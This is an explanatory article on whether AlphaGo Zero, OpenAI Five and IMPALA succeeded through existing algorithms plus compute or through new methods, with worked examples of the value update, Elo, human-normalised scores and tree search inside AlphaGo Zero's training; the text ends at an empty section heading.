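# Whether AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and IMPALA really used standard algorithms

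## What AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and IMPALA are

AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and IMPALA are artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, in October 2017. In 2018 it presented IMPALA, a single agent for dozens of video games and simulated 3D tasks. OpenAI Five, built by the company OpenAI, beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Writers on AI often cite these systems as proof that known algorithms succeed with enough computing power. Whether they prove it depends on what went into each system.

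### Reinforcement learning in a small game

Tic-tac-toe can illustrate the main ideas of reinforcement learning. The learning program, or agent, faces a situation (the current board) and chooses an action (a free square). At the end of the game it receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to each outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Before training, the policy might give each of the nine squares on the empty board a probability of 1/9. The value function estimates the future reward expected from a situation, which under these rewards is the chance of winning from that board. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim of training as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

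Suppose the agent starts with the guess that every unfinished board is worth 0.5. It can improve these guesses as it plays by moving the value of each board towards the value of the board that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current board, s′ is the next board the agent faces, and r is any reward received in between. The step size η sets how large each correction is. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, though it can be 1 in a game this short. If a board worth 0.5 leads to one worth 0.9, a step size of 0.1 raises the first to 0.54. Over many games, these corrections spread the effect of wins and losses from the final boards back to the opening moves. A formula like this, which turns experience into changes in what the agent has learned, is called an update rule.

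The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent, so it starts weak and improves as the agent does. Self-play doesn't require expert games.

Value estimates can also help train a policy directly. A crude method makes every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely. This works slowly because a win may contain bad moves that the opponent failed to punish, and Murphy attributes the slowness to the high variance of the resulting updates. An actor-critic method reduces the variance by comparing each result with the value function's prediction. A win from a board valued at 0.9 is only 0.1 better than expected, so it changes the policy much less than a win from a board valued at 0.2. The policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. OpenAI Five and IMPALA both use actor-critic methods.

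Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand board positions, so a program can keep a table with one entry for each. Go and Dota 2 have far too many situations for that, so the program uses a neural network instead. The network takes the situation as input and outputs the action probabilities and the value. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

### AlphaGo Zero

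In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules and then learned only from self-play, starting from random moves, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the system, describes a training loop. The network plays against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. It is then trained to predict the moves chosen and the eventual winner, and the improved network is used in the next round of search.

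*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports two training runs of AlphaGo Zero. The shorter one lasted about three days. It used a network of 20 residual blocks (groups of layers that add corrections to their input) and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 72 hours, this version beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo Lee had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

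For the longer run, DeepMind started again from random play with a 40-block network and trained it for about 40 days on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60–0 in online games against top professionals in January 2017. It had the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it had started from human games and used hand-made input features, so this match is the closer test of learning without human knowledge. For both runs, the evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is indirect, because it rests on victories over programs that had beaten the best humans.

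### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a map, and each team sees only the part near its own units and buildings. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in Go. At each decision, the agent receives around 16,000 numbers and picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of a network with about 159 million parameters control the five heroes. The agent played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items.

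OpenAI Five was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic update rule. It learned from self-play, 80% of it against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. Its rewards covered events during the game as well as the final result. The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but only 180 of those days were spent on actual training because of restarts and reversals. By the match against the world champions, it had used 770±50 PFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations (one PFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). This total covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The rest went to the machines that ran the games and those that chose the moves.

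In August 2018, two months into training, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the game's world championship event. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues count as wins the 3,140 games that human players abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams.

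### IMPALA

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) designed IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture) to train one agent, with one set of parameters, to handle many tasks at once. They used two sets of tasks. DMLab-30 has thirty tasks in a simulated 3D world, including finding objects, following written instructions and playing laser tag against scripted opponents. The other set is 57 Atari video games. The agent learned from each task's rewards, without self-play, and was not told which task it was on.

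IMPALA separates playing from learning. Many processes, which the paper calls actors (a different sense from the actor in "actor-critic"), play the tasks and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. The experience is slightly out of date when it arrives, so the learner applies a correction called V-trace. The system's peak speed was 250,000 frames a second, reached with 500 CPUs, one GPU and a small network training on single tasks. The deeper network behind the best DMLab-30 results ran at 30,000 frames a second with one learner GPU and 210,000 with eight.

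On DMLab-30, the best agent reached 49.4%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score on every task. A3C, the earlier distributed method used for comparison, reached 23.8%. On Atari, the 57-game agent had a median score of 59.7% after 200 million frames per game. IMPALA's multi-task success was therefore in scale and transfer rather than superhuman play. In the task-by-task scores of Espeholt and colleagues, the agent beat the human reference on three of the thirty DMLab tasks, all language tasks, and scored zero on two others.

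Transfer means that practice on one task helps with another. The evidence for it is a comparison with thirty specialists, each trained on a single DMLab task, which averaged 44.5%. The shared agent that scored 49.4% had an advantage because a population of 24 agents was used to adjust its settings during training. Without that help, the shared agent still scored 46.5%. The gain was uneven. On the task of carrying out random written instructions, the shared agent scored 66.8 points and the specialist −49.9, but on one of the outdoor foraging tasks the shared agent scored 12.2 and the specialist 34.7. On Atari the specialists were far ahead, with a mean of 957.6% against 176.9% for the shared agent. Training one agent on all 57 games has remained unusual. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) still found standard baselines for online multi-task learning on the full set lacking, and ran its own design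 studies on eight games.

### How the experiments measure skill

The percentages for IMPALA are human-normalised scores. Points in different games are not comparable, so each result is placed between two reference scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Recent work such as *ANO* (2026) uses the same formula. In the Atari game Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and a professional human player 30.5, according to the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). IMPALA's 57-game agent scored 35.67, or 118% by the formula, and its Breakout specialist scored 787.34, or more than 2,700%. In Alien, the 57-game agent reached only 31%. A few games like Breakout can pull the mean far above what the agent achieves on most games, so the median is the more informative Atari figure. For DMLab-30, the IMPALA paper instead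 caps every task at 100% before averaging, so that a very high score on one task cannot make up for a low score on another.

Go programs have no such point score, only wins and losses, and there the measure is Elo. A player's rating rises or falls with results against rated opponents, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. In the usual form of the system, player a beats player b with probability

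1 / (1 + 10^((e_b − e_a)/400))

where e_a and e_b are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points then gives a win rate of about 75%, the figure that Silver and colleagues state. (Their printed formula has the exponential function in place of the power of ten, which would give only 62%.) The 40-block AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The gap of 327 points predicts 87% wins, close to the 89 out of 100 in their match, although the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours a side. Ratings from games among related programs tend to come out too high. To tie the scale to human play, DeepMind included the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

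OpenAI tracked its agent with TrueSkill, a rating system that is also based on wins and losses but includes an estimate of the uncertainty in each player's rating. In OpenAI's version, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means a win rate of roughly 80%. A simple scripted program that could beat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254, a gap of about 18 steps of 8.3 points. Berner and colleagues rated all versions in the final form of the game, which biases the curve over time against early versions that had trained on older forms.

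These measures matter most for ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one ingredient of a system, keep the rest the same and measure the difference. For example, DeepMind trained several networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and changed only their design. Replacing the older kind of network with a residual one raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. A match against a champion can't show how much one ingredient contributes, because it tests them all together.

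An ablation measures what an ingredient adds when all the others are present, so two ingredients that do the same job can each look dispensable when removed one at a time. Long ablations also take a lot of compute. OpenAI's ablations of batch size and data quality covered only about the first week of training, at small scale, so they are weaker evidence about an agent near championship level. Berner and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose many details of the policy and training system, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations.

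## The claim that existing algorithms were enough

The claim that these systems worked because known algorithms got enough compute comes mostly from people at OpenAI, who made it about OpenAI Five. DeepMind's researchers presented AlphaGo Zero and IMPALA as advances in method.

### OpenAI's account of its own system

In June 2018, after OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had expected long games to need fundamentally new methods. The main candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets intermediate goals and another works out the individual actions. OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy and did no search. OpenAI concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", provided the algorithms had "sufficient scale" and "a reasonable way of exploring". Exploring well takes more than compute.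 An agent that acts at random is very unlikely to destroy the enemy base, so OpenAI also rewarded smaller achievements along the way.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, likewise said in GameDaily's *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*, "We actually haven't had to invent new methods." This surprised him because people plan at several levels, from a career down to a day's appointments, and the algorithms of the time had nothing comparable. According to New Equipment Digest's *Bot Conquers E-Gamer Teams in AI Breakthrough*, OpenAI used a fairly simple algorithm that it had released the year before. But it also gradually lengthened the time between rewards during training, so that the agent learned the basics before long-term strategy. That schedule was a design decision, not a result of extra compute.

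OpenAI put the claim more strongly in April 2019, after the victory over OG, writing that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It had picked Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach of existing methods and might force the invention of better ones. OpenAI attributed its win, after losses in August 2018, to eight times as much training compute. Between August and April, the agent's experience grew from about 10,000 to 45,000 years of play, and the final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

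This is good evidence that more training kept improving an agent that already worked, but weaker evidence that nothing else mattered, because OpenAI also changed the network's size and adapted the agent to new versions of the game during the run. The comparison also can't show how much PPO or the rewards contributed, because both versions of the agent depended on them.

OpenAI did run into one limit when it expanded the pool of heroes. Over several weeks of training with as many as 25 heroes, the agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI thought the network might have been too small, the training too short, or the matchmaking not good enough for the larger pool. More compute would address the first two problems but not necessarily the matchmaking.

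In their paper on OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues called scaling existing systems "the key ingredient". But they also wrote that the additional rewards were important for successful training, and that hand-written scripts controlled some parts of play. Most of the project's research effort went into reaching and using that scale, which included building Rapid, the distributed system that ran PPO.

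### The wider argument for compute

Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, changed his mind on this question before the Dota results. OpenAI (2024) published some of his emails during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that "we lack key ideas" and that large computing clusters mattered less. In June 2017 he estimated that the full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times as large as those for the one-on-one version. A month later, he argued that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware.

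In the July 2017 email, however, Sutskever wrote that several key ideas for human-level AI were still missing, and that researchers would find them once they could run large enough experiments in 7 to 10 days. On this view, compute matters partly because it helps people discover algorithms. Sutskever was also making a case for money, since he was asking for an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs).

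By late 2025 Sutskever's emphasis had moved again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. AlphaGo Zero, IMPALA and OpenAI Five all date from the first age of research.

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in those years and now runs the AI company Anthropic. In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him where this faith in scaling came from. Amodei traced it to speech-recognition work at the Chinese company Baidu, where results kept improving with more layers, more data and longer training. "I watched the same being true with Dota", he said.

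Amodei gave more detail in February 2026, in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He said he had written a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis was that clever techniques matter little compared with seven other things. As he remembered them, these were raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. He still held this view in 2026.

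The list leaves a good deal of room for algorithm design. Residual networks arguably fall under numerical stability, because they make very deep networks trainable, and OpenAI Five's rewards for intermediate events were part of its objective. So someone could accept Amodei's hypothesis and still think that both the residual networks and the rewards were essential. The document's date is uncertain. Amodei remembered that OpenAI's language model GPT-1 had just come out, which would put the document in mid-2018. OpenAI's agent could play only one-on-one in 2017, but by mid-2018 OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams.

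The best-known statement of the general idea is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing compute had beaten methods built on human knowledge. He identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. One of his examples is Go, where researchers had put enormous effort into encoding human understanding. Sutton considered this effort "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale, along with values learned from self-play.

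Sutton compared general methods with specialised ones, not old methods with new ones, though people often quote him in support of the claim that existing algorithms were enough. A new algorithm fits his thesis if it is general. AlphaGo Zero is a good example of the thesis even if its training algorithm was entirely new, because that algorithm turns compute into skill with little knowledge of Go. OpenAI Five fits less well, because its designers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to choose the rewards.

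The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks argued that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the network, the training data and the training regime, and that leaving it out was "sleight of hand". The main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human work and electricity. Brooks was writing mainly about image recognition, but the objection applies to games too. AlphaGo Zero's network was convolutional, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position.

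Alex Irpan, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made a more modest adjustment in June 2018. After the first OpenAI Five results, Irpan went from attributing AI capabilities about equally to hardware and software to a 60–40 split in favour of hardware. Irpan had expected long time horizons to need something beyond PPO, and saw a similar pattern in a recent contest on retro video games, where tuned versions of existing algorithms had won. But Irpan also pointed out that OpenAI Five read the state of the game directly from the software, in more detail than any human could take in. Each agent could therefore work out what its teammates were doing, which may explain some of the teamwork without any new method for cooperation.

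### Compute for playing and compute for training

DeepMind's researchers made no comparable claim about their own systems. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues introduced "a new reinforcement learning algorithm" that put look-ahead search inside the training loop. Espeholt and colleagues called IMPALA's V-trace "novel" and named Retrace, a 2016 correction method, as the closest earlier work.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said at the press briefing for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available", according to Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. He reasoned that AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, while its predecessors had used more than ten times as many, and that it had trained in days instead of months.

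The difficulty is that these are the chips the programs used while playing matches. Training also needed a search before every move of self-play. Each search consisted of 1,600 simulations, and a simulation normally ends with the network evaluating one new position. If a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, the longer training run needed roughly

29,000,000 games × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 7 × 10^12 simulations,

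or 7 trillion. The shorter run, with 4.9 million games, needed about 1.2 trillion. These are rough figures, because 150 moves is a typical length for a game of Go and AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its clearly lost games early. They also leave out the test matches. After every 1,000 updates of the network, the new version played 400 games against the best one so far, which adds about 1.2 million games to the longer run.

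Four TPUs could not have played the shorter run's 735 million moves in three days. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so one machine playing the moves one after another would have needed more than nine years. To finish in time, DeepMind needed around 1,100 searches running at once. If each search occupied a four-TPU machine like the one used in the matches, that comes to about 4,500 TPUs.

Updating the network took much less computation than the search. The longer run had 3.1 million updates of 2,048 positions each, or about 6.3 billion positions. For every position the network trained on, the search ran about a thousand simulations.

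Other evidence points to a large training budget. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the hardware at $25 million. Nature applied this figure to the four TPUs, but that would make each chip worth more than $6 million, so Hassabis presumably meant the training hardware. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo, though this was a competitor's guess and he did not specify the version. In a 2018 talk, reported by Scott Martin in *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says*, Sutskever said that AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He saw AlphaGo Zero as an example of how closely progress follows compute.

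The remark about data has a similar problem. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from more than 100,000 human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it trained on 29 million games it played against itself. It had far more data than its predecessors, and it used compute to generate that data.

Silver's comparison supports the narrower claim that AlphaGo Zero made much better use of its hardware during a match, since it played better than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth of the chips. Extending this claim to training would require the total training compute of both programs, but Silver compared only the calendar time, days against months. DeepMind's experiments with different networks on the same games are stronger evidence that algorithms matter, because they hold the training data fixed.

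### The argument step by step

The claim that existing algorithms were enough can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. The algorithms already existed.
2. The builders added only compute.
3. The system then succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

Therefore, compute was the missing factor.

The reasoning is sound if the premises are true, because when only one thing changes between a failure and a success, that thing made the difference. But each system fits at least one premise poorly. The first premise is doubtful for AlphaGo Zero and IMPALA, whose designers described central parts of them as new. IMPALA also fits the third premise less well, because it improved on earlier agents but stayed below human level on most of its 3D tasks.

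OpenAI Five fits the first premise better, but the second, that the builders added only compute, is doubtful. OpenAI also added a specially designed reward, scripts, a hand-built interface to the game, and tools for altering the network during training. A defender could reply that this is ordinary engineering, which any competent team could supply. That may be true, but then the second premise has to become "the builders added only compute and engineering", and the conclusion has to change too. This revision also brings back Brooks's objection, because much of the human ingenuity went into the engineering.

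If compute was the only thing OpenAI Five's builders lacked, that is because they already had everything else they needed, including suitable algorithms. So even if the argument succeeds for OpenAI Five, it doesn't show that algorithms in general are unimportant, or that a larger cluster will solve the next hard problem. OpenAI noted that its approach needs an amount of experience that may be impractical to collect outside games and simulations.

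This argument also has a selection problem, because people make it about projects that succeeded. If other teams gave known algorithms more compute and failed, they had less reason to publish, so a list of famous successes may overstate how often the approach works.

### Four meanings of "standard"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "standard", or "existing". When someone applies it to an algorithm, they may mean any of four things:

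- Published earlier: other researchers could read about the method before the project began.
- Usable unchanged on other problems: the method contains nothing specific to one game.
- Standard in the update rule: the update rule is a known one, whatever surrounds it.
- Standard in the full system: the network design, search, rewards, interface, scripts and training infrastructure are also known ones.

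A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. The hand-made patterns in older Go programs had been in print for years but were useless in any other game. V-trace was new in 2018 but isn't specific to any game or task.

| Meaning of "standard" | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published earlier | Tree search and residual networks were; the training algorithm was not | PPO was, by about a year | Actor-critic learning was; V-trace was not |
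| Usable unchanged on other problems | Mainly in two-player games with known rules and no hidden information | PPO is; the rewards and scripts are not | Yes, across 3D tasks and Atari games |
| Standard in the update rule | The loss function was ordinary; the use of search to produce its targets was new | Yes | No |
| Standard in the full system | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI Five had a standard update rule in a straightforward sense, and none of the three systems was standard as a whole. OpenAI used "today's algorithms" to mean PPO and similar methods. Its own paper contradicts the reading that the phrase covers everything that went into OpenAI Five.

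OpenAI published PPO in 2017, about a year before it announced OpenAI Five. PPO was therefore an existing algorithm, but not a decades-old one that only needed more compute. Part of the team's advantage may have come from having a recent method that its own laboratory understood well. However, PPO is a variant of older actor-critic methods, so its age depends on whether one counts from PPO itself or from the first of those methods.

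The choice of PPO also made some difference. Early in the project OpenAI considered other methods, including Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, and evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to the network and keep those that help. Berner and colleagues report in a footnote that PPO was the first to show progress. They don't describe a comparison at full scale, so another method might have caught up later. But the footnote is evidence against the idea that any known algorithm would have done equally well.

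Tree search in AlphaGo Zero raises a different problem. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go in 2006, and earlier versions of AlphaGo used it to choose moves in matches. AlphaGo Zero also used it in training, to produce the moves that its network learned to imitate. This had partial forerunners, but Silver and colleagues considered the combination new. AlphaGo Zero can be counted as a new algorithm even though most of its parts were old. How the parts were combined matters more for this argument, because the combination allowed more compute to produce better training data.

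### The methods of 2010 on the hardware of 2018

A cleaner way to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms is to ask whether a team in 2010, given 2018 hardware but only the methods of its own time, would have built these systems.

For Go, the team would have had several important components. Convolutional networks dated from 1980, and the general method of repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy dated from 1960. Tree search was four years old. Some programs had also learned Go from self-play. RLGO judged a position by adding up learned weights for every 3-by-3 pattern of stones on the board, and NeuroGo used a neural network whose design reflected human knowledge of the game. According to Silver and colleagues, both reached only a weak amateur level.

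RLGO relied on a sum of small patterns, which can't represent a ladder, a sequence of captures that may run across the whole board. More compute would have given RLGO more accurate weights but would not have removed this limit.

Tree-search programs had better prospects. They had reached a strong amateur level with the help of hand-made features, and a faster computer would have made them stronger, because they play better with more simulations. In theory, this kind of search finds the best move if it runs long enough, but with about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, Go has about 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. So the programs would still have needed a much better way to judge positions, which AlphaGo Zero got from a deep network. Two techniques that made its network trainable, batch normalisation (which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range) and residual connections,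 appeared only in 2015.

It therefore seems unlikely that the methods of 2010, unmodified, would have produced AlphaGo Zero. It is clearer that more compute was also needed. If Sutskever's ratio of 300,000 refers to the longer training run, AlexNet's compute would have covered only about 100 of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games, too few to train it with any algorithm.

Dota 2 is better evidence that older methods were enough. A single long short-term memory (LSTM) layer held 84% of the parameters in OpenAI Five's network. The LSTM is a design from 1997 that carries information forward from one moment to the next. Actor-critic methods were also well known by 2010. A team limited to the methods of that time would have lacked PPO and some techniques for making training more stable. It isn't clear whether a simpler update rule with the same compute would have failed or just learned more slowly.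 Only a full-scale run could settle that, and it would have been very expensive.

In a more generous version of the experiment, the team could use the hardware for research as well as training. Sutskever's 2017 email implies that it would soon have found the missing methods, because it could have tried many more ideas at a useful size. This is perhaps the best argument for the importance of compute, but it makes compute a cause of better algorithms, which is very different from saying that the existing ones were enough.

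The two halves of the experiment also make it hard to divide the credit between method and compute, as Irpan did with the 60–40 split. If a result needs both a certain method and a certain amount of compute, removing either one loses the whole result, which doesn't show what percentage each contributed. The amount of compute a better method saves in reaching the same level of skill is more clearly defined.

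## Tree search inside AlphaGo Zero's training

The case for calling AlphaGo Zero's algorithm new is that it uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in training as well as in matches. The basic search procedure is the same in both.

### One simulation, step by step

Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to another position. The tree grows through repeated simulations, 1,600 of them for each move of a training game. Silver and colleagues store four numbers for every branch:

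- P, the prior: the probability the network gave this move when it first evaluated the position.
- N, the visit count: how many simulations have passed through the branch.
- W, the sum of the evaluations from those simulations.
- Q, their average, W/N.

Each simulation has three steps.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches one that the network has not evaluated. The score of a move is

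   Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

   where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

2. **Expand and evaluate.** The network takes the new position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program adds a branch for every legal move, with the network's probability as P and the other three numbers at zero.

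3. **Back up.** The program retraces its path to the root. At each branch on the way it adds 1 to N, adds v to W and recalculates Q. A good position for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of v alternates from move to move.

For example, suppose c is 1 and the moves from the root have had 100 visits in total, so that √(ΣN) is 10. Two of the moves look like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
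|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.5 × 10/61 ≈ 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.20 | 0.70 |

If no other move scores higher, the next simulation explores B. The network gave B a much lower probability than A, and B's average is slightly worse, but four evaluations are weak evidence. If the next two evaluations of B are both 0.30, its average drops to 0.43 and its bonus to 0.14. Its score is then about 0.58, so the search returns to A.

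The original form of MCTS evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. The "Monte Carlo" in the method's name refers to these random playouts. AlphaGo Zero uses its network's value estimate instead, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) suggests that another name might now suit the method better.

### From the search to the training data

When the simulations are finished, the program chooses a move according to the visit counts at the root. The probability of playing move a is

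π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves b and the temperature τ controls how much the choice varies. If three moves have 60, 36 and 4 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. At 0.5 these become about 73%, 26% and 0.3%, and as τ approaches zero the program always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, which produced varied openings, and a temperature close to zero after that.

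Visit counts are more reliable than the average values, Q. A move can have a high Q by luck after a single visit, but it usually collects many visits only if its Q stays high.

For every position in a game, the program saves the search probabilities π and the eventual result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

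l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted value v is from the game's result. The second measures how far the network's move probabilities p are from the probabilities produced by the search. The third penalizes large parameters, and its constant c (0.0001) is unrelated to the constant in the selection rule.

Suppose the network gave the three moves above 50%, 40% and 10%. The second term is then 0.838, and it would reach its minimum of 0.803 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network also predicted a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train image classifiers, but unusually, the program produces its own labels.

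### Why imitating the search improves the network

The network's move probabilities are a first guess, which the search tests by examining the positions that follow. Suppose the network gives 50% to a capture that loses to a clever reply. Simulations that try the capture soon reach bad positions, so its average value falls and later simulations mostly try other moves. The capture might end up with 5% of the visits. Training then lowers its probability in this position and, because the network generalises, in similar ones. The next search starts from better probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations on bad moves and can look further ahead. The value estimates also improve, because they are trained on the results of games in which both sides used search.

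Silver and colleagues describe this as an approximate form of policy iteration, a 1960 method that repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. The search does both the evaluation and the improvement. The method is approximate because the network never matches the search exactly.

The search may also explain why training was stable. Agents that learn by self-play often forget old skills or cycle, with each version beating only the last. In a 2017 online question session, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, discussed why AlphaGo Zero had avoided these problems with the users gwern, a writer on AI, and ThomasWAnthony, a researcher with a very similar algorithm. Silver said that the search makes a large improvement first and the network then only has to copy it, which seemed more stable than improving the policy in small steps.

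Thomas Anthony agreed, and he could rule out some other explanations because his own system trained stably without a slowly changing store of past games, added noise or use of the board's symmetries. He argued that an agent with no look-ahead learns to steer towards positions that its opponent plays badly, and only later learns that the weakness was temporary. A search tends to find the opponent's better reply before the network learns to aim for the position. This explanation is plausible, but gwern pointed out that DeepMind's paper had no experiment comparing stability with and without search.

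### Where the parts came from

Before MCTS, game programs mostly used minimax search, which looks at every line of play to the same depth. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) credits Rémi Coulom's 2006 tree search with the first promising results in Go and the board game Hex. One reason was that it concentrated on the best-looking moves.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied a rule for this in the same year. They treated each choice in the tree like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts, and scored each move by

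average result + c · √(log ΣN / N)

This rule explores moves with few visits but has no prior, so it treats all untried moves alike. In 2011 Christopher Rosin published a rule that also uses predictions of which choices are good. AlphaGo Zero's selection rule is a variant of Rosin's. Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's selection step almost identical to that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015.

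Earlier work had also trained policies on the results of a search. In 2003 Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr proposed trying each action many times in simulation, labelling the best one as correct and the others as wrong, and training a classifier on these labels. The improved policy then guided the next round of simulations. Silver and colleagues call this a precursor of their own policy training. A later version also learned a value function and achieved the best results of its time in Tetris, but it relied on simple simulations and hand-made features. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate MCTS in Atari games. Their search never used the network, so training could make the network imitate the search more closely but could not improve the search.

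Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm as DeepMind and called it Expert Iteration. A network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a tree search (the expert), and the improved network then guides the search. They tested it on 9-by-9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its win rate to only 56%.

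They also found that training the network on the full distribution of visits, as AlphaGo Zero does, worked better than training it only on the move chosen. Both networks predicted the search's move with almost equal accuracy, but the one trained on full distributions was about 50 Elo points stronger. After more training, their program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the leading Hex program, with the same number of simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.

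The two groups worked independently. Silver said in the question session that DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper on 7 April 2017. The first version of Expert Iteration, which had no value network, became public that May, and AlphaGo Zero became public in October.

The new step was to combine a deep network with search so that each could improve the other, starting from random play. *Learning to Play* also treats this combination as the main conceptual innovation. It was not among the published methods of 2016, but two groups found it within months of each other, which suggests that it was a fairly natural step once deep networks and MCTS were both well known. Anthony and colleagues used the method to beat a strong program at a small game with modest computation. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which mastered full-size Go, used about 100,000 times as much in training.

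### What search adds during play

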